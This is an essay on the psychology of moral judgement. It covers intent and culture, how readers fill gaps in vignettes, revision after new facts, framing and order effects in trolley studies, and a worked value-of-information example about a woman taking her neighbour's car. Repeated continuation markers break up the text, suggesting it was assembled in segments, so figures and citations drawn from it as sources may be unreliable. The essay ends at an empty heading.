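People still treated actions as causes more readily than omissions, and still saw effects brought about as a means as more intended than side effects. Cushman and Young conclude that these ordinary judgements of cause and intention explain much of the moral difference people see between acting and failing to act, and between means and side effects. People may therefore judge in line with the doctrine of double effect without following it as a moral principle. They see the death of the man pushed in front of the trolley as more intended than the death on the side track, so they condemn the push more.

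### Where mental states count for less

Most of these experiments recruited people in Western countries. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) gave stories about intentional and accidental wrongs to people in Los Angeles, rural Ukraine and eight small-scale societies. Kupfer and colleagues report that the people in Los Angeles and Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than the others did. The eight societies have dense kinship ties and a strong sense of collective responsibility. People in some Pacific societies believe that nobody can really know another person's mind, and anthropologists have watched them settle disputes by discussing what somebody did and what resulted.

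Barrett and Rebecca Saxe later warned against dividing societies into those that consider a person's state of mind and those that ignore it, because the importance of intent varied with the story everywhere. When the Turkana, herders who raid one another's cattle, accuse a raider of desertion, they argue about his motives, such as cowardice, before they punish him.

The effect of intent may also depend on the kind of wrong. Young and Saxe (2011) found that intent made less difference to judgements of purity violations, such as incest and eating forbidden food, than to judgements of harm. People were less willing to excuse someone who committed incest by accident than someone who hurt another person by accident. Dungan and Young (2019), in *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm*, asked participants in a brain scanner to attend either to why the person acted or to how.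 These instructions increased the difference in activity between harm and purity violations in brain regions that people use to think about other minds.

More recent studies contradict the finding. According to Kupfer and colleagues, intent matters equally for disgusting and harmful acts when the stories give the same information about it. The same was true in Iran, where purity has great moral importance. Kupfer co-wrote two of the three studies they cite for this, so confirmation from others would help. Their explanation of the earlier claim is persuasive, however. Accidental incest may disgust us as much as deliberate incest, but that disgust is a reaction to the event. Seeing somebody stabbed would horrify us whether or not it was an accident, but we would judge the person holding the knife very differently in the two cases.

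Criminal law usually follows the ordinary pattern. Courts punish intentional wrongdoing more than recklessness and recklessness more than negligence, and they do not usually punish accidents. Under strict liability, a court can hold someone liable without proof of a guilty state of mind. English law treats drink-driving this way, and generally treats breach of contract similarly. Many jurisdictions used to excuse dog owners for a first bite, because until then the owner had no reason to think the dog dangerous, but several now hold the owner responsible for the first bite too.

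Under other rules, courts consider a person's state of mind but measure it against what a reasonable person would have known or done. An English court held a learner driver to the same standard as a qualified driver. Another upheld the conviction of a man who took LSD and killed his partner while believing he was fighting snakes, because he had brought that state on himself.

Strict liability rules are weak evidence about how people judge wrongness. Legislators may adopt them because states of mind are hard to prove, because the fines are too small to justify the expense of investigating, or because someone who keeps tigers is best placed to stop them escaping. A person can accept all these reasons and still think the owner of an escaped tiger did nothing wrong.

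Kupfer and colleagues explain the variation by whether it is worth working out what somebody intended, which takes effort and can go wrong. It is more worthwhile when we are deciding whether to trust the person in future than when we mainly want to deter others. People who do a second task while making a judgement can still tell that a harm was accidental, but they condemn it more harshly than usual. The second task does not change how they judge failed attempts to do harm. This fits the idea that forgiving an accident takes effort, because people have to overcome a strong reaction to the harm to take the good intention into account.

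One weakness of the theory is that costs and benefits are easy to find once we know how people judged. The theory would be more convincing if researchers estimated them in advance. It does make one fairly definite prediction, that people should look harder for an innocent explanation when a friend has done wrong than when a stranger has. Few studies have tested this.

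## How do people fill gaps in a story and revise when a new fact arrives?

When people look for an innocent explanation of what a friend has done, they add details that nobody told them, and readers of vignettes do the same. "Ana takes her neighbour's car without asking" gives no motive, but few readers imagine that Ana has none. One may picture a joyride, while another pictures two old friends who routinely borrow each other's things, so the two readers judge different versions of the story.

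### What readers add

Readers fill only some of the gaps in a story, and what they add depends partly on what the rest of the story makes relevant. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which people read either that someone used a basketball when a boat sank or that a basketball was well worn, and then said whether basketballs float. They answered yes faster after reading about the boat, presumably because a sinking boat makes floating relevant.

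McHugh and colleagues think moral judgement works similarly. On their theory, judging an act wrong means putting it in a category, which people do afresh each time based on what matters in the situation. In one of their examples, a person lies about what somebody else did, perhaps to cover for them or to give them a chance to come forward. If a story mentions only the lie, readers have to guess the reason.

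The most important detail readers add is often a motive. Carlson, Bigman and colleagues (2022), in *How inferred motives shape moral judgements*, review evidence that people judge an act partly by the motive they think lies behind it. People can think less of a helpful act if the motive seems selfish, and can partly excuse a harmful one if the motive seems principled. When a vignette omits the motive, a reader's judgement may therefore depend on one the reader supplied.

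Readers fill gaps using clues such as the outcome and the agent's past. A severe injury, for example, can make the agent seem careless, which Kupfer and colleagues call "backwards inference". To test the effect of the agent's past, an experiment in *Moral contamination* had 68 people read about Leonard, who runs into a burning building to save a child's kitten. In one version he works for an organisation that helps homeless people, in another he is a rapist, and in a third the story gives no background. All three were meant to show him acting on impulse, so that readers wouldn't suspect a hidden motive. His history still affected how people judged the good deed, but the experiment found no such effect for bad deeds. Readers may have doubted that a rapist would act without a hidden motive, or they may have believed it and still not wanted to give him credit.

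Schein points out in *The Importance of Context in Moral Judgments* that in ordinary life we may also have a relationship with the people we judge. Ana's sister would know whether Ana and the neighbour were friends, but a participant in an experiment has to invent the friendship or assume there isn't one.

### When readers doubt the story

Researchers can close some gaps in a story by stating more details. Trolley problems, for example, usually specify how many people will die and what would save them. But Ryazanov and colleagues (2018) found in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* that people substitute their own estimates of what would probably happen, and that these estimates affect their moral judgements.

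Doubts about whether an act would work complicate the comparison between diverting the trolley and pushing the man. It is easy to believe that a switch will divert a trolley but hard to believe that a man's body will stop one. Someone who refuses to push may suspect that the man would die and the trolley would kill the five anyway. They would then be rejecting an act that adds a sixth death and saves nobody, and they could do so even if they thought it didn't matter whether a death is a means or a side effect. Researchers can check for this by asking participants how likely they thought each outcome was.

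Two readers who give opposite verdicts on Ana may therefore agree on every moral principle. To find out, we can tell both readers the missing detail, for example that Ana and her neighbour regularly borrow each other's cars. If they then agree, their original disagreement was probably about the facts. If they still disagree, they may hold different moral views or have filled some other gap differently.

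Agreement can mislead us in the same way. Two readers may both condemn Ana, one because he imagines a theft and the other because she thinks even close friends should ask. Hearing about the friendship would change only his verdict.

The problem also affects experiments that compare two versions of a story. In Alicke's experiment, the versions differed only in what the speeding driver wanted to hide, but readers may have imagined drivers who differed in other ways too. Adding the driver's record to the story would help if readers believed it.

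### The man who broke into his neighbours' houses

Mann and Ferguson (2015), in *Can We Undo Our First Impressions?*, studied what happens when people learn that they filled a gap in a story wrongly. Participants read about a man who violently broke into his neighbours' houses and took precious things. They then learned that the houses were on fire and the precious things were young children. Everything they had first read was still true, but the man was a rescuer rather than a burglar.

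Other participants read the same opening and then an unrelated story in which the man saved a baby who had fallen onto train tracks. *Reframing of moral dilemmas reveals an unexpected "positivity bias" in updating* (Kim, Theriault and colleagues, 2022) describes this story as equally positive. Both groups learned that the man had saved a child's life, but only the first group learned anything new about the break-ins.

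Mann and Ferguson measured implicit evaluations, automatic reactions to a person that researchers detect without asking people what they think of that person. In a typical test, a face appears briefly before an unfamiliar symbol, and the participant rates how pleasant the symbol is. People tend to rate the symbol lower after a face they dislike, even if they try to ignore the face. Some theories predict that such reactions change slowly, even in people who have consciously changed their minds.

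The fire turned these reactions from negative to positive, while the baby on the tracks only made them less negative. Mann and Ferguson found this reversal with more than one measure across seven experiments, but only when participants thought actively about the new information. Reactions also changed considerably less in participants who did not report reinterpreting the earlier events, according to *can we undo our first impressions*, a summary published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists.

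The fire has more effect because it removes the reason for disliking the man. A burglar who saves a baby has still committed burglary, so readers have to weigh a bad act against a good one. The fire shows that the man wasn't committing burglary at all. It also explains the details that made him look guilty, since he had no time to knock. In Ana's story, the standing offer also removes the objection to her taking the car. If we learned instead that Ana had once saved a drowning stranger, we might think better of her, but we would have just as much reason to think she should have asked.

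A sensible reader judging the break-ins *should* therefore respond more to the fire than to the baby. In the experiments, automatic reactions to the man followed the same pattern, though these reactions are not judgements about whether he acted wrongly.

Part of a first impression can also persist after a new fact reverses the rest. In two experiments about people who did harm to save someone, Korkmaz and Ferguson (2022), in *Reinterpreting Negative Behaviors*, found that reinterpretation reversed implicit evaluations of those people but not their association with threat. That association may be reasonable, because a man who can break down a door to reach a child could also do it to hurt someone.

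A claim can also be withdrawn rather than explained. In *Did he or didn't he?*, participants read 27 statements about a man called John, which in some conditions included a negative claim that the researchers later retracted. The researchers found only mixed evidence that the retracted claim continued to affect impressions of him. A bare retraction might work less well than the explanation about the fire, because readers may still wonder why anyone accused John, but neither study compares the two.

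### Two judgements of one story

The fire replaces a motive that readers had only guessed. In many real cases, though, we learn that somebody had a second motive in addition to the first. Kim and colleagues wrote 24 stories of this kind, including one about Gregory, a fishing boat captain who decides not to buy expensive nets that would kill fewer dolphins. In one version, buying them would force him to lay off many of his crew, who would struggle to find other work. In another, he sells dolphin fins on the black market and would lose that income. Participants judged him, learned the other reason and judged him again.

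Half the stories about Gregory and the others began with a relatively good reason and ended with a selfish one, or the reverse. The rest ended with a detail meant to be morally irrelevant. Participants answered either "Are his actions moral?" or "Is he a moral person?" on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first study, with 122 people, answers to the two questions did not differ significantly. Asking whether something is "moral" may not prompt people to separate the act from the person.

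Stories with only the good reason had an average rating of 4.01, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and those with only the selfish reason averaged 2.71. Learning the good reason after the selfish one raised the rating by 1.24 points to 3.95, while learning the selfish reason after the good one lowered it by 0.67 points to 3.34. The irrelevant details made little difference, although they raised the ratings of the selfish agents by 0.24 points. Some of these details, such as visiting one's parents, may have seemed mildly good.

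Kim and colleagues called the larger rise a "positivity bias" and found it again in two more studies, with 549 and 514 people. In the last one, some participants read about a second, unrelated decision by the same person instead of another reason for the first decision.

| Study | What participants learned second | Change when the good part came second | Change when the selfish part came second |
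|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another reason for the same act | 1.24 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Another reason for the same act | 1.38 | 0.97 |
| 3 | Another reason for the same act | 1.09 | 0.79 |
| 3 | An unrelated decision | 1.01 | 1.25 |

When the decisions were unrelated, the selfish part seemed to have more effect, but the difference could have been due to chance. These participants also read 14 sentences about each person instead of 9.

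Kim and colleagues suggest that a good reason draws attention to the situation. If Gregory would have to lay off his crew, readers may see him as facing a hard choice and not just as greedy. In the second study, participants said they learned more about the situation from good reasons than from selfish ones, with average ratings of 4.80 and 3.75 on a seven-point scale. Those who learned more also revised their moral judgements more favourably.

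However, this accounted for only about 5 per cent of the effect. In the third study, the researchers asked separately whether the cause of the behaviour lay outside the person and whether it was temporary. Judgements about outside causes accounted for about 9 per cent of the effect of another reason for the same act, and judgements about temporary causes for almost none. Most of the effect therefore needs another explanation. The researchers did not vary what participants believed about the causes, so even these small percentages may not reflect cause and effect.

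The "positivity bias" in the first study may have a simpler explanation. Readers might give the complete story the same rating, *X*, whichever reason they learn first. Their ratings would then rise by *X* − 2.71 in one order and fall by 4.01 − *X* in the other. The rise is larger whenever *X* is above 3.36, the midpoint between the two starting ratings. So readers who think that saving the crew's jobs largely justifies Gregory's decision would show a "positivity bias" even if they revise just as readily in either direction. The final ratings in the two orders averaged about 3.65, which fits this explanation.

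The order of the reasons also affected judgements. The complete stories scored 3.95 when the good reason came last and 3.34 when the selfish one did. Participants who learned the good reason last ended up almost as favourable as those who had not yet heard the selfish reason. Kim and colleagues suggest that the order of evidence may also affect jurors. But participants who answer the same question twice may guess that the new fact is supposed to change their answer, and the researchers acknowledge that such guesses could have contributed to the positivity bias.

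### Is it easier to lose a good name or a bad one?

Many earlier studies found the opposite asymmetry, called a negativity bias, in which bad acts that follow good ones change people's view of someone's character more than good acts that follow bad ones. In a study that Kim and colleagues cite, mutilating a small animal damaged a good impression more than donating a kidney repaired a bad one. Participants in these earlier studies typically read about several unrelated acts, such as a woman giving money to charity and then heckling a speaker on human rights.

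It can be reasonable to give harmful acts more weight than helpful ones when judging someone's character. Cruel people sometimes give money to charity, but kind people seldom mutilate animals, so mutilating an animal is better evidence of character than giving to charity. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews two explanations for why helpful acts may be weaker evidence. A helpful act may serve a hidden purpose, such as winning someone's trust to exploit it. People may also help because others expect them to, whereas someone who does harm usually does it despite social pressure.

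A good reason for an act that already looks bad is evidence about the act more than about the agent's character. The crew's jobs make Gregory's decision about the nets easier to defend, but they do not show that he is kind in general. A reader could therefore show both a negativity bias about character and the positivity bias that Kim and colleagues found.

In Monroe and Malle's (2019) *People systematically update moral judgments of blame*, participants blamed someone for a violation, learned more about its cause or the person's state of mind, and judged the blame again. In most of the experiments, they raised their blame for aggravating facts about as much as they lowered it for mitigating ones. They did so even when they had to do another mental task at the same time. The exception was the experiment with political partisans. The overall pattern fits Malle's model of blame, because a new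 answer to one of the model's questions can move blame either way.

On Alicke's model, people should have resisted mitigating facts in general, not just when judging their opponents. But equally large revisions are only informative if the new facts are equally strong, and it is hard to say how much bad news about a person's motive would match the good news that they had acted by accident. Monroe and Malle asked about blame for an event, while Kim and colleagues asked whether an act or person was moral, so their different results do not necessarily conflict.

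Beliefs about bad people can also change quickly without any new explanation of what they did. Siegel and colleagues (2018) had participants watch people choose repeatedly between making money and sparing someone else from painful electric shocks. Participants were less certain about those who chose the money, and revised their beliefs about them faster. The researchers suggest that this helps people preserve relationships, since a bad impression may be mistaken and friends sometimes behave badly. They note that much of the research on negativity bias used extreme and rare behaviour, such as theft or violence, from which people may draw firmer conclusions.

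How far a rating can fall also depends on where it starts. Even the better version of Gregory started in the middle of the scale, because he let dolphins die to protect his crew. Readers therefore had little admiration to lose when they learned about the fins. If he had seemed to give up his own wages to save the dolphins, and then turned out to be selling them, his rating could have fallen much further.

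## Which details should leave the verdict unchanged?

Anyone who learns that the houses were on fire ought to think better of the man who broke into them. But people also change their verdicts because of irrelevant details or a different wording of the same story. Being sensitive to context is good only when the details are relevant, so we need a way to tell which ones are.

### Three ways to test a detail

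One way to identify details that should leave the verdict unchanged is to ask the person judging whether they would give them as reasons. If someone condemns Ana more harshly when the car is red, but on reflection would never give its colour as a reason, the colour has apparently misled them. However, people don't always know what they are responding to, and they may invent a justification afterwards. The test also misses facts that matter without being reasons, such as the petrol in the tank.

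We could instead ask whether a detail matters across many cases. If holism is right, this generality test fails too, since even the colour of the car matters when the neighbour has lent only the red one. A widespread bias would also pass the test if we counted how often a detail *influences* people. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled experiments that described the same outcome either positively (lives saved, for instance) or negatively (lives lost). The wording made a similar difference whether or not lives were at risk. To count how often a detail *should* influence people, we would already need to know when it should.

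The firmest test is whether two tellings describe the same facts. If they do, they should get the same verdict, because moral verdicts supervene on the facts. But this covers only rewording and reordering. Saying that the car is red adds a fact, and the test doesn't establish that this fact is irrelevant. Two sentences with the same literal meaning may also lead readers to believe different things.

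A holist therefore cannot write a list of details that never matter. For each detail, we have to hold the rest of the story fixed and ask whether the detail is a reason, changes the force of another reason, or is evidence of a fact that is a reason or changes the force of one.

### Wording and order in experiments

Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, tested changes in wording and order that left the facts the same. More people agreed with diverting a runaway trolley when the question was worded as saving the five than when it was worded as killing the one. The order of the dilemmas also affected responses when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but order had no major effect in two other series. Petrinovich and O'Neill stressed that such effects were not always large and did not always appear.

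Defenders of philosophical method replied that most of the early experiments tested people with no training in philosophy, and that trained philosophers' judgements might be steadier. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this the "expertise defense". Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) tested it in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* and found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. People who first read about pushing a man in front of the trolley usually call it bad, and then judge diverting the trolley more harshly than they otherwise would. Those who first read about diverting the trolley tend to accept that, and still reject the push.

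In a larger 2015 study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated diverting the trolley and either pushing a man in front of it or dropping him there through a trapdoor, on a scale from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad").

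Participants also chose between programmes for dealing with a disaster. In one problem, 600 people would die without a programme. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, while the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise saves nobody. Half the participants read how many people would "be saved", and the other half read how many would "die".

| Measure | One version | The other version |
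|---|---|---|
| Average rating for diverting the trolley | 3.2 when it came first | 4.2 when it came second |
| Rated pushing and diverting the same | 24% when diverting came first | 45% when pushing came first |
| Rated the trapdoor and diverting the same | 46% when diverting came first | 70% when the trapdoor came first |
| Philosophers who chose the gamble | 32% with "be saved" | 79% with "die" |
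| Other participants who chose the gamble | 43% with "be saved" | 83% with "die" |

Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects of order or wording, and neither did familiarity with the problems or having held a stable opinion beforehand. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two trolley acts the same when they read about diverting the trolley first, compared with 56 per cent when they read about it second.

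Some of the order effects may be rational. Participants who read about diverting the trolley first had to rate it before they knew about the push. *Sacrificing objects instead of persons* names two prominent explanations of order effects: the emotion that pushing arouses and the causal structure of the acts. If the causal explanation is right, reading about the push first may help people notice that diverting the trolley also kills someone.

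That excuse does not apply to opinions that people give after reading every case. At the end of the 2012 experiment, philosophers said whether killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect implies. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 per cent of those who read about diverting the trolley before the push endorsed the doctrine, against 46 per cent of those who read the cases in the opposite order. When the experimenters also varied the order of a pair of cases about moral luck, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. But the result did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59 per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when diverting came first and 62 per cent when it came second. We should therefore be much more confident that order affects ratings of the cases than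 that it affects philosophers' principles.

The order in which people read the cases may also affect their judgement of Thomson's loop case, in which the trolley saves the five only by hitting the one. Demaree-Cotton (2014), *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, includes an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues on whether one may divert the trolley onto the loop. Of those who had just read about the push, 56 per cent disagreed that it was permissible, compared with 34 per cent of those who had just read the ordinary switch case. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, wondered whether his colleagues accept diverting the trolley in the loop case because they first read it alongside the ordinary case. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence against double effect than it seems.

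### Does framing make moral judgement unreliable?

In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used such results to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgements are justified without support from other beliefs. If changing the wording or order turns "wrong" into "not wrong" while the facts stay the same, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken. He argues that judgements subject to framing effects are unreliable, that many moral judgements are subject to them, and that we ought to know this. He concludes that we are not justified in trusting those judgements without independent confirmation. He allows that inference from other beliefs could still justify a moral judgement.

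Demaree-Cotton answers that a process can be open to framing and still be reliable enough, just as we still trust eyesight although it is sometimes wrong. For her, reliability depends on how likely it is that a different frame would have changed the verdict, which she estimates from the difference between groups.

One of Demaree-Cotton's examples is an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron. In the story, Nick lies about a defect in his car to sell it to Kathy, who is a stranger in one version and a friend in another. Of the participants who read the stranger version first, 88 per cent judged the lie to a friend worse, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers from this 22-point difference that a different order would have changed about 22 per cent of these judgements and left the other 78 per cent unchanged.

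Across 30 comparisons with framing effects, an average of 80 per cent of judgements were unaffected by the framing. Sinnott-Armstrong had given a 45 per cent chance of error as an example of too much, and Demaree-Cotton thinks 80 per cent stability is probably enough to give an intuition some initial justification. She also expects framing to matter less outside these experiments, because most of them used strange dilemmas that few people have firm opinions about. In several studies, for example, order did not affect judgements of the push, though the 2015 study later found a small effect.

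McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, object that a difference between groups does not measure the chance that a frame determined a particular person's judgement. An experiment in Demaree-Cotton's table shows why. Participants said whether Jim, or "you" in another version, had a moral obligation to shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 53 per cent said yes about Jim and 19 per cent about "you". Among philosophers, 9 per cent said yes about Jim and 36 per cent about "you". In an equal mix of the two groups, 31 per cent would say yes about Jim and 27.5 per cent about "you", a difference of only 3.5 points, although the wording made a large difference in both groups.

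Opposite changes cancel out in this way whenever we compare totals, so the frames changed at least 20 per cent of judgements in those experiments and left at most 80 per cent unchanged. However, her average leaves out comparisons that found no framing effect.

A better method is to show both frames to the same people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of framing effect and concluded that the results strengthen the case for scepticism about some moral judgements. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 framing experiments, with 49,564 participants, and found that switching between positive and negative wording moved the average judgement by half a standard deviation when different people saw each version. Correcting for small studies that were probably never published reduced the estimate to 0.22 standard deviations, which psychologists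 would call a small effect.

People sometimes change their judgement even when the frame stays the same. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 288 people judged the same dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart, with only the characters' names changed. Ten per cent moved from one side of the scale to the other for the push, as did 16 and 20 per cent for two other dilemmas. Some may have thought of a good reason to change their minds, but any who did not are a further source of inconsistency that Demaree-Cotton's figure does not include.

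Her figure also measures stability, not truth, so a prejudice that stayed the same under every rewording would count as perfectly stable. Andow points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can affect how strong an intuition is even without reversing it, which is a problem for philosophers who weigh one intuition against another.

The sceptic therefore has a fairly strong case against relying on a bare intuition about the loop, but a much weaker one against the judgement that Ana should not have wounded her child, because people hold that judgement firmly and can easily give reasons for it. How much error we can tolerate also depends on how bad a mistake would be, which we cannot determine by experiment.

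### Relatives, vivid suffering and physical contact

Other details add facts, but moral theories differ on whether those facts matter. Suppose the man on the side track is the bystander's brother. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally, so on that view a bystander who spares him because he is her brother is biased, though perhaps forgivably. If we have special duties to our relatives, the relationship is a reason to spare him, and she would be at fault for ignoring it.

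The same disagreement affects how we read the experiment about Nick's car. Both sides can agree that the order of the stories should not matter. But a strict utilitarian may think the 66 per cent who judged the lie to a friend worse were mistaken, unless betraying a friend does more harm. Someone who believes in special duties to friends will think the other 34 per cent were mistaken.

Vivid description is harder to classify. *It's not right but it's permitted* reports that a highly emotional telling has a significant but subtle effect on how wrong people think an act is. If the vivid version tells us that the child is in much greater pain, that is a reason to change the verdict on any theory that counts pain. If it only repeats what we knew, its effect is a bias on most theories. One could still defend vivid description as a cure for inattention, since it is easy to read "the child is bleeding"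 without taking in what that means. But on that defence, a writer who describes the child's wound at length should give equal treatment to the neighbour who needs her car to get to dialysis.

Physical contact affects how bad people judge an act to be. In the 2015 study, participants rated the push 5.3 for badness on average and the trapdoor 4.5. Yet when Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is better or worse than harming them less personally, about 60 per cent said it was the same, and more of the rest said "better" than "worse". By the reflection test, contact looks like a bias for most of these people.

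A utilitarian would reach the same verdict whether the man is pushed or dropped through a trapdoor. So would a defender of double effect, because the man is a means to saving the five either way. But someone could hold that laying hands on a person violates them in a way that pulling a lever does not. Others might say that a willingness to push reveals something about the agent, and that readers let this affect their view of the act.

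Asking people for their considered opinion may not settle the question, because the cases they have just read can influence that opinion too. Among philosophers who had read about the trapdoor, 32 per cent said that personal harm was morally better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had read about the push. Verdicts can also depend on whether people judge acts separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* describes experiments in which people judging each act separately rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one indirectly to save a few. The ranking reversed when people saw the two acts together. Seeing both may have made the numbers easier to compare. That is an improvement if the numbers matter more than the directness of the killing, but this is disputed.

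Calling an influence a framing effect can therefore involve a moral claim, as Demaree-Cotton acknowledges. We can call the effect of saying "saved" rather than "die" a bias by assuming only that equivalent descriptions deserve the same verdict, but calling the effect of contact or kinship a bias requires a view about what makes acts wrong.

### When new words carry new facts

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect speakers to say what is relevant and to give as much information as is needed. People who read vignettes probably expect the same. In a one-sentence story, "Ana takes her neighbour's red car" makes the colour sound important, and a reader may guess that the neighbour treasured the car. "Ana takes the car while her neighbour is asleep" suggests stealth, though Ana may just not have wanted to wake anyone. Readers who change their verdict after such a sentence may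 be responding sensibly to what they inferred.

How people read the numbers may explain part of the difference between "saved" and "die". Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss David Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first wording than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it in the first and gamble in the second.

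They doubt that this explains their results. If it did, the wording should have had the same effect in both disaster problems that participants answered, but choices in the second were closer to an even split. Experts on framing should also have realised that the numbers were exact, yet the effect was no smaller for them. But the evidence from the second problem is not decisive, because participants had just answered a similar problem with the opposite wording, which could have shown them how to read the numbers.

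Replacing "Jim" with "you" more clearly gives readers new information. Demaree-Cotton points out that readers know a lot about their own motives and abilities, and about how they would feel after shooting someone, but almost nothing about Jim. She therefore doubts that the replacement changes only the frame.

McDonald and colleagues reply that the appeal to hidden information needs checking case by case, and that judgements are still unreliable if they change when the descriptions really are equivalent. We can check this as we did when two readers disagreed, by telling everyone the missing detail. Suppose readers told that Ana had "helped herself to" the car condemn her more than readers told that she had "taken" it. If they still do so when both groups know about the neighbour's standing offer, a guess about permission cannot explain the difference.

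## How can one missing detail reverse an estimate, and when should a judge ask?

A reader who hears that Ana "helped herself to" the car may guess that she had no permission. A careful reader would treat this as a guess, consider other ways to fill in the story, and give more weight to the likelier ones. We can call each way of filling in what a story leaves unsaid a completion. If *V* measures how right or wrong an act was, from −1 (clearly wrong) to +1 (clearly right), the estimate for an incomplete story is a weighted average:

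*V*(story) = Σ *P*(completion given story) × *V*(completion)

The sum covers all the completions, whose probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that "Ana takes her neighbour's car without asking" has only two completions. With probability 0.1 she is driving a bleeding child to hospital, which we value at only +0.6 because the neighbour still hasn't agreed. With probability 0.9 she is joyriding, which we value at −0.8. (All the numbers about Ana are invented.) The estimate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.66, so the act looks wrong.

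We then learn there is fresh blood on the back seat. Suppose we would find such blood after 90 per cent of emergencies but only 2 per cent of joyrides. To update the probability of each explanation, we multiply it by the chance of blood under that explanation and divide by the sum of the two products, 0.108.

| Completion | Probability before | Chance of blood | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
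| Emergency | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Joyride | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.17 |

The new estimate is about +0.37, so the act now looks right. The blood on the seat is evidence of an emergency, which is a reason to take the car, though the blood itself is not. It changes the probabilities of the completions but not their values. Default logic needs no probabilities here, because learning of the emergency defeats the rule against taking the car.

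The formula adds up the values of the possible completions of a story. Each completion has a single value, however the reasons within it combine, so a holist can use the formula, and Kagan's objection to adding up the separate features of one story does not apply.

The formula depends on which completions we consider. Our list omits the neighbour's standing offer, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. Multiplying zero by anything gives zero, so no evidence could make us suspect an offer we had not thought of.

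### When a detail reverses the estimate

An estimate can reverse only if some completions of the story have positive values and others have negative ones. If Ana had either gone for a joyride (−0.8) or forgotten to ask (−0.3), every average would lie between those two numbers, so evidence about which happened could only make the act look more or less wrong.

The detail must also be much more likely under one completion than under the other. In our example, the estimate becomes positive when the probability of an emergency exceeds 4/7, or odds of 4 to 3. The odds start at 1 to 9, so the detail has to be more than 12 times as likely in an emergency as on a joyride. Blood is 45 times as likely. Fast driving might be only one and a half times as likely (60 per cent against 40), which would raise the estimate from −0.66 to −0.60. The red paint is equally likely either way, so it would not change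 the estimate.

If we look and find no blood, the estimate falls to −0.78. The average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, is still −0.66, so a judge who is about to look cannot expect the evidence to favour Ana on balance. There is about a one in nine chance of a large change in her favour, and otherwise there will be a small change against her.

### What a question is worth

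A judge who lacks a detail can sometimes ask for it. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) describes such questions as a distinctively human way of balancing caution against the pressure to act. Decision theorists value a question by how much its answer would improve the decision. *Value of Information* (2026) takes this idea from a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer and turns it into a rule for AI agents. For each question, the agent works out how good its best decision would be after each possible answer and takes the average. From this average it subtracts the value of deciding now and a penalty for asking. The agent asks the question with the highest result, if that result is positive.

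Suppose a judge must either condemn Ana or excuse her. Condemning her when there was an emergency has a loss of 5, excusing her after a joyride has a loss of 1, and a correct decision has no loss. If the probability of an emergency is 0.1, condemning her has an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, and excusing her has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A judge who has to decide now should condemn her. A decisive answer would remove the expected loss of 0.5, so it is worth up to that amount.

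| Question | Expected loss after the answer | Worth of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency? (answered truthfully) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Is there blood on the back seat? | 0.068 | 0.432 |
| Was she driving fast? | 0.5 | 0 |
| What colour is the car? | 0.5 | 0 |

The question about blood is nearly as good as a decisive one. The judge still judges wrongly if there is blood after a joyride (0.018 × 1) or no blood after an emergency (0.01 × 5), but both cases are rare.

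The judge gains nothing by asking whether she drove fast, although the answer would change the probability of an emergency. That probability would rise to 0.14 if she drove fast and fall to 0.07 if she did not. Given how bad each mistake would be, the judge should condemn her whenever the probability is below 1/6, so neither answer changes the decision. *LAVOIR* (2026) describes a system that skips questions for this reason. When a customer wants to return a purchase, the system asks about the seller and the problem, but not about three other things that could not change which team should handle the case.

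The decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be, so it can differ from what the estimate alone suggests. If the probability of an emergency were 0.3, the estimate would still be negative, at −0.38, but condemning Ana would have an expected loss of 1.5, against 0.7 for excusing her. A judge who thinks it much worse to condemn the innocent than to excuse the guilty should therefore sometimes excuse an act that looks wrong on average.

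A question may be less useful than the table suggests. If Ana would claim an emergency whether or not there was one, her answer is no help to the judge, who would do better to look at the back seat. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) also notes that a question may matter for politeness or for a relationship even when its answer is useless. "Why did you take my car?" can sound like an accusation, which is a drawback if Ana has just come back from the hospital.

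### What the average hides

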